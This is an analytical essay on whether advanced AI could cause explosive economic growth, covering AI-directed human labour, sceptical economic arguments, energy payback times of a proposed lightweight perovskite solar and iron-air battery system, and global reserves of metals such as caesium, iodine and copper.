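Electrical equipment may be a more immediate problem. American buyers of large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and their users, have recently waited two to four years for delivery. Power plants that opened in the United States in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Much of this time passes in a queue, while the manufacturer fills older orders or the grid operator studies older applications. More transformer factories would shorten the wait, and a firm can avoid the grid by building a power plant next to its factory. But waits can grow this long when demand outgrows a small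 industry, and an economy that doubles its energy supply in four years would put many small industries in that position at once.

The same caution applies to building times. Tesla built a large factory in Shanghai in 168 days, but it bought from established suppliers who were not all rebuilding their own plants at the same time. Mines take longer. A critic in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar gives averages of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Even if robots halved the last two figures, a new mine at a known deposit would take over two years to open, so much of the metal for the first doubling would have to come from existing mines.

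### People working under AI direction

Robots would be scarce at first, so Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI systems direct human manual workers, who would be plentiful. Each worker might carry a phone or wear a camera and microphone, so that an AI could watch the work and give advice as it happens. With data from thousands of workers, AI could also redesign the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects hour by hour. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI can do the cognitive work.

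Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three gains: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who move to manual jobs. The product is twelve, which they round to ten.

The first factor rests on two studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. If performance follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. A worker at that level produces 1.6 times the average in one study and 1.9 times in the other. Advice through an earpiece would have to bring nearly everyone up to this level, although some of the difference comes from strength, dexterity and years of practice. Davidson and Hadshar allow for AI to push people beyond today's best, but have no measurements of this.

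David Manheim objects that the gain could instead be far larger, because the best workers may be much further ahead than a normal distribution implies. Davidson and Hadshar cite, for a different purpose, a study in which workers three standard deviations above average were 25 times as productive as the median, measured in dollars. That may be true of some occupations, but it is hard to imagine the best bricklayers laying 25 times as many bricks as the median bricklayer.

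For firms, they rely on three papers suggesting that a rise of two standard deviations would multiply productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. Their threefold gain is towards the top of this range. Binder's own allowance for better management is a gain of only about 17%, because he thinks AI could close no more than a third of the measured gap between plants.

The third factor has the least support. Davidson and Hadshar write that moving office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X", but cite nothing for it. Many people could change jobs, and night shifts would let them use machines that now stand idle. But once the machines are busy around the clock, doubling the number of workers would not double output.

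The three gains also overlap, since workers are productive partly because their firm is well run. More fundamentally, tenfold physical output needs far more electricity and ore, however skilfully people work. A well-advised crew can waste less aluminium, but the smelter still needs roughly as much electricity per tonne. In Binder's model, an economy with abundant robots takes 4.9 years to produce eight times as much energy, even with no production lags and no growth in consumption. To raise output tenfold "within a few years", the present economy would have to grow faster than that without the robots. AI direction could plausibly bring large gains in work that depends on skill and coordination, such as construction and repairs, and so help the economy change its mix of industries sooner. But a tenfold gain in total physical output is much less plausible.

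### The case for slower growth

Economists' forecasts are far lower than any of these figures. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that AI would add about 1% in total to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. That is a reply to Acemoglu's estimate, but a sceptic can accept that AI will one day do all the work and still doubt that growth will be explosive.

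Past growth rates support such a sceptic. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by 30%. No large economy has come near this. China sustained about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and its best single years were around 15%. In Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, the sceptic grants that growth has accelerated before and could do so again, but notes that several transformative technologies have arrived since the first Industrial Revolution without causing explosive growth. The counterargument is that none of them could replace workers in general. Factories with electric motors still needed people to run them, so the supply of workers continued to limit growth.

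Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, put more weight on *diffusion*, the gradual spread of an invention into everyday use. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit the motors. On this view, the speed of diffusion depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change, and smarter software does not speed that up much.

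Binder replies that automated workers could learn a firm's existing methods, so they would arrive more like skilled recruits than like a new kind of machine. This is reasonable for office work but helps less with heavy industry, where someone still has to design, approve and build new plants. Binder also argues that slow diffusion would only delay the explosion by a few years, which matters little beside the uncertainty about when such AI will exist at all. This holds only if the delay is short. If it lasted for decades, growth might never be explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in world output spread evenly over 80 years, which is only about 12% a year.

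They consider 80 years implausible and think the change to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most. The same rise spread over 40 years averages 26% a year, still below their threshold. But they expect most of the growth to come late, because the last tasks to be automated hold back everything else. Growth could therefore be explosive in the last few years of a slow transition, even if the average stayed below the threshold.

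Regulation could have a similar effect without banning anything. Suppose that law or distrust of AI keeps people in charge of certain decisions, so that a fraction f of all tasks stays in human hands while machines do the rest at almost no cost. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output then rises once, by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where ρ measures how well tasks can replace one another and is negative when they replace each other poorly. If they cannot do so at all, the factor is simply 1 ÷ f, which gives Binder's twentyfold growth when people keep one task in twenty. If people keep a quarter of all tasks and ρ is −2, output rises eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is 23% a year, which would be extraordinary by past standards but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu regard both values as pessimistic, since estimates of how well machines replace labour suggest a ρ between about −1.2 and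 −0.14.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth altogether. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machinery. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work more like nuclear arms control, which slows the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power. But England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines. A government can usually stop a steel mill or a power line on its own territory, and ordinary permit rules already delay many such projects by years.

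Another objection is that demand might not keep up with output. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) argues that people remain the final customers even if AI does all the work. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the economy would fill up with unused capital, like China's empty housing developments. Rich people also run out of time to enjoy what they buy. The essay predicts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but questions whether 30% a year could last.

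Demand would not limit the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. That demand depends on poor people having money to spend or governments spending it for them, and neither is certain when wages no longer provide most people's income. Beyond that level, demand is more likely to be a limit. Raising energy use to match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs would take 13 doublings, an increase of about 8,000-fold. It is difficult to see ordinary consumers asking for that much, so somebody would have to want the growth for another reason.

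Military rivalry is the most obvious source of demand beyond what households would buy. A government can order drones and shells in far greater quantities, and it may fear ordering fewer than its neighbour. Binder uses the same argument against regulation. He argues that if the United States renounced automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base, and that even an agreement between the two would have to bind every other country that could acquire the robots. He calculates that a two-year head start means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year.

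In his own model of the transition, that advantage is much smaller at first. Two years after full automation, the leading country would have many more machine factories but less than twice its original energy supply. A rival would have some time to notice and respond, or to negotiate. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated in a few countries, which would make an agreement easier to enforce in the early years than later. Competition gives states a strong motive to expand, but states have sometimes accepted limits on their weapons despite strong motives not to.

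When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview, he commented that Binder's work is of little help in judging how likely an industrial explosion is. These replies don't fully answer him, because they give reasons to think that each obstacle could be overcome, not that people will overcome all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They warn against much confidence in that figure, since it relies on applying economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

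## How soon a solar power system repays its own energy

A growing economy has to expand its energy supply, and in Binder's model of the transition this takes longer than expanding anything else. Most of today's supply comes from fossil fuels. Binder does not expect these to support much growth, because burning them fast enough would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before the reserves ran out. Nuclear power stations are large and slow to build, and wind and hydropower are too limited in scale. That leaves solar power, but solar panels take energy to make, which limits how fast the economy can grow.

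The *energy payback time* is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as its builders spent on it. Suppose a panel takes an energy E to build and delivers a power p. Its payback time is then T = E ÷ p. An economy with N panels that puts all their output into making more can build N × p ÷ E of them per unit of time, which equals N ÷ T. The stock of panels therefore cannot grow at a rate higher than

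g = 1 ÷ T

even if labour, land and machines are free. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.69 × T. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build and produces 10 MJ a day repays itself in ten days, so a stock of such panels could double in a week at best. If the owners spend only a quarter of the output on new panels, doubling takes four weeks.

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected to their faster figures, arguing that if panels take about a year to repay the energy used to make them, a factory that runs on them cannot double in weeks, however clever the AI in charge. Another reader replied that no law of physics fixes the payback time at a year. Both are right, so the question is how far engineers could shorten the payback time.

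### What panels cost in energy today

A present-day silicon system repays its energy in about one year, depending on location, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a regularly updated survey from the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany. The previous year's edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2025) gave 1.1 years for northern Europe and 0.9 for the south. Manufacturers have shortened the payback time largely by using less silicon. They needed about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024.

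These figures depend on how a panel's output is counted. Analysts usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which contains two to three times as much energy as the electricity itself. This makes sense for calculating how much fuel a panel saves, but an economy that runs on panels alone has no fuel to save, so only the electricity should be counted.

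*Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026), a preprint by a physicist at the University of Bern, counts only the electricity a solar plant produces as its energy return. A large plant in Central Europe takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours (MWh) to build per kilowatt of capacity and produces 1.1 to 1.2 MWh per kilowatt a year, so it repays its energy in 1.7 to 2.0 years. Studies that trace the supply chain further back find that building a plant takes 3.5 to 4.0 MWh per kilowatt, which takes three years or more to repay. These times are too pessimistic for an all-electric economy, because Beck still counts the energy used to build the plant as fuel. At a sunnier site that produces about 1.4 MWh per kilowatt a year, Beck's plant would repay its energy in about a year and a half.

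Binder reaches nearly the same figure with a different method. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he returns to the American input-output tables. He assumes that robots do the work, plants run day and night, there are no offices, and electricity from large solar plants like today's replaces all fossil fuel. Under these assumptions, the power sector takes 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to reproduce itself, including the electricity its suppliers use. Every other industry he lists takes about a month or less to make the amount of its own product that its reproduction requires.

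The economy can then grow at no more than 0.48 a year, which doubles it in 17 months. With today's mix of fuels, the limit is 1.15 a year. Replacing fossil fuels with present-day panels would cut the maximum growth rate by more than half, a much larger reduction than Binder's earlier allowance for more expensive mining and energy. People who wanted the economy to grow quickly would have a strong motive to keep burning fossil fuels until they had better panels.

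### Why better smelting saves little

Making the materials with less energy shortens the payback time. The *embodied energy* of a material or device is the energy used to make it, starting from raw ore. Thermodynamics sets a lower limit, the *Gibbs floor*, on the energy any process needs to make a material from its natural sources. The limit is named after Gibbs free energy, which measures how much work a chemical change requires or releases.

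Iron ore is mostly iron oxide. Splitting 160 grams of iron oxide into 112 grams of iron and 48 grams of oxygen takes at least 0.74 MJ, or 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron. The metal stores this energy and releases it when it rusts. Aluminium binds oxygen more strongly, and its minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram.

The table gives the values that Binder uses for some of the materials in his design.

| Material | Embodied energy today (MJ/kg) | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg) |
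|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon power switches | 66 | 8 |
| Thin aluminium oxide coating | 200 | 0.02 |

The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of the minimum energy required, because most of the energy they use goes into removing oxygen from the ore, which is unavoidable. Decades of effort have barely changed this ratio. Recovering more waste heat requires more heat exchangers and finer control, and building that equipment also takes energy. Plastics are also close to their minimum, since much of their embodied energy is the fuel value of the oil or gas they are made from.

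The energy floor for copper is below zero because burning the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than extracting the metal from the ore requires. But this floor leaves out the work of digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Engineers may also not know how to close a large gap between actual energy use and the floor. For titanium, industry still relies on an old and wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

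Even if every process used only the minimum possible energy, which no real factory could achieve, the payback time of Binder's complete power system would fall only by a factor of three to four. Using less material could shorten it far more. Most solid materials take between a few and a couple of hundred megajoules per kilogram to produce, whereas a sheet of glass is thousands of times thicker than the layer that absorbs the light.

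### A power system that lasts one year

Manufacturers build silicon panels to survive about 25 years outdoors, and most of a panel's mass is there for that purpose. If the stock of panels doubles every 16 days, those at least a year old make up less than a millionth of the total, so this durability is wasted. Binder, with help from Claude, therefore designed everything to last one year and made each part as light as he could.

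His panel is a plastic film that robots roll out on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples, whereas a glass-covered panel weighs roughly 10 kilograms. Two layers of *perovskite*, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, generate the electricity. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one captures the infrared that passes through, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture, which destroys perovskite.

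The film takes 4.1 MJ per square metre to make. The plastic sheets account for about half of this and the moisture barriers for most of the rest, while the perovskite itself accounts for only about 7%. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of the light into electricity under test conditions. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre on average, counting nights. After a further allowance of a fifth for dust, heat and other losses, the film delivers 40 watts. It repays its own energy in

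4.1 million joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 100,000 seconds,

or a little over a day.

Copper cables collect the current from the solar film in the desert, and a converter in the middle of each hectare raises the voltage for transmission. Together, the cables and converters add about 1.9 MJ per square metre to the energy needed to build the system. An overhead line of bare aluminium then carries the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. A higher voltage allows a thinner conductor but requires taller towers, and the total energy required is lowest at around 500,000 volts.

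Binder chooses iron-air batteries to store energy for the night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again in air. The method is attractive because ore takes almost no energy to obtain, whereas a battery made of refined materials takes far more energy to make than it can hold. The iron-air cell still takes 3.8 MJ to build for every megajoule it can deliver, and it returns only about 55% of the electricity put into it. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90%, but they contain about ten times as much material for the same capacity.

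For a system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the energy cost per watt of average output is as follows.

| Part | Energy cost (MJ per watt) | Days of output | Days at the Gibbs floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.15 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The film takes more energy per watt here than on its own because the system needs extra film to make up for losses in the batteries and the line. Almost two-thirds of the energy invested in the system goes into moving and converting electricity, so the repayment time depends heavily on distance. The system with storage repays its energy in 4.3 days if the power is used next to the panels, and in 28 days with 3,000 kilometres of line. Leaving out the batteries saves energy only over short distances, because all the power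 then has to travel in daylight, with a peak at noon, and the line needs about 2.5 times as much conductor. At 1,000 kilometres the system without batteries takes 12.3 days to repay its energy, longer than the one with them.

### Delays and the energy in the factories

A power system with a payback time of 10.4 days could double in about a week. This assumes that new equipment starts generating power as soon as energy is spent on making it, and that building the factories takes no energy.

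The first assumption causes little error, provided that the robots work without avoidable delays. Most steps in making the parts take a few hours. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for only about 4% of the energy. Newly laid film generates no power until sunrise. Weighted by energy, the average delay is 2.4 days, which lengthens the doubling time from about seven days to nine.

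The energy used to build the factories makes a larger difference. If an aluminium smelter runs for 30 years, that energy adds very little per tonne of metal. But in an economy that grows at a rate g, the average age of a machine is 1 ÷ g, or ten days at 10% growth a day. Machines that new have made little, so each unit of their output accounts for a large share of the energy used to build them.

Binder measures this with a *breakeven time*, the time a plant must run before the energy embodied in its product equals the energy embodied in the plant. His aluminium cell is a steel tub on a concrete pad, lined with firebrick and holding a bath of molten salt between blocks of carbon. It embodies 2,630 gigajoules (GJ), more than half of it in the carbon. The cell makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. At 76 MJ per kilogram, that aluminium embodies about 62,000 GJ, or 170 GJ for each day of production.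 The breakeven time is therefore 2,630 ÷ 170, or just under 16 days.

Making the aluminium for the power system accounts for 2.97 of the 10.4 days of direct payback time. Growth at a rate g increases this to

2.97 × (1 + 16 × g) days.

At g = 0.054 a day, it comes to about 5.5 days. Repeating the sum for all 36 processes gives a payback time of 10.4 + 154 × g days for the whole system. The growth rate is still one divided by the payback time, so it has to satisfy

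g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

and the solution is 0.054 a day, or 20 a year. The power system now doubles in 13 days. Faster growth makes the factories younger and so more expensive in energy, which in turn holds growth back.

The factories also take time to build. Binder had Claude estimate the build time for each plant, which came to two to three weeks for most and up to five weeks for the aluminium cell and the porcelain kiln. Those two take longer because workers have to heat their linings slowly to keep them from cracking. With these delays included, the shortest doubling time is 16 days for the main design and ranges from 9 to 23 days across the four designs.

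| Design | Direct payback | Doubling time, with factories | Doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the panels, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| At the panels, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The building times seem implausibly short, since even Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days, but the doubling time depends on them less than one might expect. If every plant took 168 days to build, the same equations would give a doubling time of about a month for the main design, or about seven weeks if every plant took a year. The delay applies only to the energy used to build the factories, which is modest when a plant needs only weeks to make products that embody as much energy as the plant itself.

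Binder's plants are also lighter than existing ones. American aluminium producers have a breakeven time of 38 days on the same measure, compared with 16 for his. Most of the other large contributors differ by a factor of one to six. Transport differs most, by a factor of 19, partly because today's lorries spend much of their time parked. When he assumes that the system's suppliers use the same equipment as American industry, the doubling time before delays rises from 13 days to 32. Combining this heavier equipment with 168-day building times would raise the doubling time to roughly two months.

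### How far the design could fall short

Binder says the biggest open assumption in his storage design is the battery's catalyst, a carbon material containing iron and nitrogen that helps the cell take up oxygen from the air. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year (8,760 hours). If it fails, using simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%. Builders would then need somewhat more film, but the payback time would hardly change.

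The estimate depends more on the film. About 98% of the panels made in 2024 were silicon, and nobody yet produces double perovskite cells on a comparable scale. Binder cites a laboratory record efficiency of 28% and expects whole modules to reach 22–25%, so the 25% he assumes is at the top of his own range. Durability is a greater worry than efficiency. The plastic sheet is less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, and over a year wind, hail and blowing sand could make holes in it that let in moisture. Some of the elements in the design are also scarce.

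Independent work supports Binder's argument but finds a much smaller saving. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (2026) reports that perovskite tandems without silicon take just over a sixth of the energy to make that tandems with silicon do, almost entirely because refining silicon wafers takes so much energy. If a tandem with silicon repaid its energy in a year, one without it would take about two months, whereas Binder's film takes little more than a day. The rest of his saving comes from giving up glass, frames and long life. The same review notes that most assessments leave out inverters, wiring and transport.

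Beck's inventory includes such parts, so we can compare Binder's design with today's equipment piece by piece. The next table shows the energy required per watt of *peak* capacity, which is the output in full sunlight and the industry's usual measure.

| Part | Large solar plant today, Beck (MJ per peak watt) | Binder's design (MJ per peak watt) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel or film | 4.3 | 0.016 |
| Mounting | 0.7–0.9 | 0.0006 |
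| Inverter or converter | 0.65–0.72 | 0.006 |
| Local cables | 0.29 | 0.002 |

Binder's parts embody between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy in today's parts. Beck counts the fuel burned to generate electricity, but this difference in accounting explains at most a factor of three. Even if making the panels took no energy, Beck's plant would still need eight months or more in Central Europe to repay the energy used to make the rest of it. The fast payback therefore requires engineers to slim down the entire power system. Cables and electronics have much less unnecessary durability to remove than a sheet of glass does.

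Even if every part took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the payback time would be about 100 days and the power system could double in just under three months. That is still faster than the four to eight months he gives for the whole economy to double with existing methods. He says the precise numbers are not worth taking too seriously, but he considers a payback time of the order of ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials. This limits the effect of a mistake about any one material, but it offers less protection against a general tendency for designs on paper to be lighter than working ones.

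Storage is harder to judge. The energy that Binder allots to batteries implies that they hold about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week or a dark winter. Beck examines this problem for a Central European grid with 80% wind and 20% solar power, using the *energy return*, which is the energy a system delivers over its life divided by the energy needed to build and maintain it. The wind turbines and panels alone have an energy return of 10.7 to 16. Adding an hour of batteries lowers this to between 7.1 and 12.5, and adding a full day of batteries lowers it to between 0.7 and 2.3. A system with a return below 1 never repays its energy. Storing hydrogen for the winter gives a better return than a full day of batteries, at 3.4 to 7.7.

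Binder's system lasts a year and repays its energy in 10.4 days, an energy return of about 35. This conflicts with Beck's result less than it seems to, because Beck assumes northern weather and present-day industry, while Binder assumes a sunny site and batteries made mostly of ore. Binder's batteries take two days of the system's output to build. Enough of them for a week of storage would take about 27 days of output and raise the payback time of the whole system to around 35 days. A new economy could also put its panels in deserts and let some factories slow down in bad weather. Other factories can't stop for long. The bath in an aluminium cell, for example, freezes solid if the power is off too long, which is also a problem for designs that have no storage and run their factories only in daylight. Beck's figures do show that a short payback time depends on batteries that take little energy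 to build. If batteries take a lot of energy to build, a solar economy that runs through the night might grow slowly or not at all.

### Whether energy is the tightest limit

The power system's 16-day doubling time sets only an upper bound on how fast the economy could grow, because Binder's method counts only the energy that the power system and its factories require. In his tables for the present economy, oil and gas extraction takes the longest of any industry to reproduce its own product, at about 40 days. If that were the only limit, the economy could grow at a rate of 9 per year. The maximum for the economy as a whole is 1.15 per year, almost eight times lower, because a growing economy has to produce the equipment for every industry at once.

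Binder also calculates that if energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Free energy should raise an all-solar economy's rate much more, from 0.48 to about the same 1.5, since the rest of its industry is similar. In the near term, then, lighter solar power would mainly allow an economy to stop using fossil fuels without growing more slowly.

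For the economy to double in weeks, all other industries would have to be redesigned as drastically as Binder redesigns the power supply. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to be much of an obstacle, and his estimates of breakeven times for smelters give some support to this. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and require more advanced manufacturing. Physics is little help with these because no formula gives the minimum equipment needed to make a chip, in the way that the current a power line carries can be used to calculate how much aluminium it needs. The 16-day figure is evidence that energy would not prevent such growth, but it doesn't show whether something else would.

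### How fast solar power has grown so far

The world had almost 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity at the end of 2025, up from 2,276 GW a year earlier, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), a fact sheet from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA-PVPS). Capacity grew 31% that year, a rate that would double it in 2.6 years. Between 2014 and 2024, it grew by an average of 27% a year, doubling about every three years.

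IEA-PVPS puts new solar capacity in 2025 at 698 GW, whereas the IEA's figure, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), is 605 GW. Countries differ in whether they report the capacity of the panels or of the grid connection, and in whether they count a plant when it is finished or when it starts delivering power. Either figure gives a doubling time of between two and a half and three years.

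Solar output in 2025 was about 2,800 terawatt-hours, an average of 320 gigawatts. This is less than 2% of the 18 terawatts that humanity uses, so solar output would have to double almost six times to match it. That would take 15 years at the 2025 pace of growth, or three months at one doubling every 16 days.

Energy payback has not limited the solar industry's growth. With a payback time of one year, solar capacity could double in about eight months if all its output went into making new panels. The panels installed worldwide in 2025 took about as much energy to make as they will deliver in their first year, which is roughly a quarter of what all solar panels produced in 2025. Factory capacity has not been a limit either. IEA-PVPS describes persistent overcapacity, a fall of more than 60% in Chinese panel prices since 2023, and losses of nearly $5 billion for the manufacturers. The difficulties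 now are connecting new plants to the grid and selling power at noon, when there is often too much of it.

These difficulties are already slowing growth. Yearly additions rose by 93% in 2023, by about 30% in 2024 and by 16% in 2025. For 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF expects 584 GW, almost 11% less than its count for 2025, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that analysts at GlobalData also expect a decline, the first since 2018, which they blame on policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan. They expect additions to recover from 2027. If BloombergNEF is right, total capacity will grow by about 20% in 2026, a rate at which it would double in almost four years.

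The IEA forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 gigawatts a year, about as much as was added in 2025, and would slightly more than double total capacity in six years. Capacity would then grow by a steady amount each year instead of exponentially.

This record reflects what customers and grids can absorb, so it is a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could build panels for its own use. Such an economy would not have to wait for buyers or permits in the same way, but it would still have to build the grid. In Binder's main design, the cables, converters and lines take more than three times as much energy to build as the panels.

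## What the Earth can supply and how much heat it can shed

An economy that doubled its solar power every few weeks would quickly outgrow the world's mines. For each of nine elements, Binder compares the amount his lightweight solar power system would contain with the amount geologists know of. He considers four sizes: 18 terawatts (today's energy use), 100 terawatts, 1 petawatt (PW, a thousand terawatts) and 6 PW, his figure for covering all the land on Earth with solar film.

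### Reserves and resources

The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a *resource* as a natural concentration of a material that somebody could profitably extract now or might be able to later. *Reserves* are the part that miners could profitably extract on the date of the estimate. They grow when prices rise or companies explore more, so USGS describes them as a working inventory. USGS collects reserve figures from governments, companies and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and some national figures stay the same for years because nobody has supplied a newer one.

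In 1970, the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have extracted about 712 million tonnes since then, yet reserves stood at 980 million tonnes in 2024. Together, the copper mined since 1970 and the reserves remaining in 2024 are six times the 1970 reserves. Identifying that much minable copper took 54 years, or about 21 years per doubling. To keep up with an economy that doubled every year, robots would have to survey and drill about twenty times as fast. Geology doesn't rule that out, but nobody has tried it.

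The next table gives Binder's amounts in millions of tonnes. The last column, calculated from them, shows how large the system could grow before using up present reserves.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.19 | no figure | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 | 70 TW |
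| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1.1 PW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | 11 PW |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 | over 200 PW |

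Caesium and iodine, both ingredients of the perovskite that absorbs the light, run short at less than four times today's energy use. Caesium is the harder problem. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, notes that nobody publishes official production figures and that the United States uses at most a few tonnes of caesium chemicals a year. An 18-terawatt system would need about 60,000 tonnes of caesium. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources* finds that deposits of pollucite, the main caesium ore, cluster around two grades, 2.4% and 0.035% caesium oxide. At the lower grade, a mine has to process about 70 times as much rock per tonne of caesium. Rubidium can replace caesium in many uses but is no easier to obtain, according to Tuck. Binder thinks engineers could design a film without caesium, but he has not designed one.

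Iodine is more plentiful, but the industry that produces it is tiny. USGS's *Iodine* (2026) puts world output at about 34,000 tonnes in 2025. At that rate, producing the iodine for an 18-terawatt system would take 48 years, so the industry would have to grow enormously before reserves became the main concern. The oceans hold another 90 billion tonnes, at a concentration of 0.06 parts per million. Even a plant that captured all the iodine in the seawater it processed would need about 17 million tonnes of water per tonne of iodine. Lifting that water by ten metres would take about 0.15 MJ per watt of solar capacity, adding less than two days to the system's energy payback time of 10.4 days. Pumping alone therefore does not rule the method out, though separating the iodine would take more energy.

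Binder expects tin to become scarce near 1 PW. His table also shows nickel reserves running out at about that point, though he does not mention this. Almost all the nickel is in the batteries, so factories that ran only in daylight would need very little. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region of the Pacific seabed, also holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose nodules. By 2025 no company had mined them commercially, mainly because regulators had not finished writing the rules.

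Tin has no comparable fallback. Ordinary rock contains about 2 parts per million of tin, compared with 63 of copper, according to USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information*. Getting a kilogram of tin would therefore require processing at least 500 tonnes of ordinary rock, about 2,500 times as much as copper miners now process per kilogram of copper. A large build-out would probably have to replace the tin in the film with something else.

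The 1.5 billion tonnes of copper that Binder lists as resources would run out at 1.7 PW, with film on less than a third of the land. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, reports another 3.5 billion tonnes of undiscovered resources, meaning ore that geologists expect to exist but have not located. With those, copper would last to about 5.7 PW. Binder's statement that copper would become a limit only once film covered most of the land holds only if miners find this additional ore.

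A copper shortage would still do little harm, because aluminium can replace copper in power cables and electrical equipment, as Flanagan notes. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make, so the two wires take about the same energy to make. The Earth's crust is about 8% aluminium.

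The table counts only the material in the system at one moment, but Binder's equipment lasts just a year. Replacing it hardly matters while the economy doubles every few weeks. Once growth stops, builders have to replace the whole system every year. Even if they recovered 90% of each element from the worn-out equipment, ten years of replacements would use as much new material as the original system.

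### Poorer ores, oil and precious metals

Long before a metal runs out, miners have to turn to poorer ore. When ore contains half as much metal, they must dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of metal, and they need roughly twice the equipment. Smelting costs do not change, because mills first turn the ore into a concentrate of standard quality.

Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that the grade would fall to 0.37% in an economy twice the present size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times. At 0.15%, mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do now. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can isolate. Its atoms are held within ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

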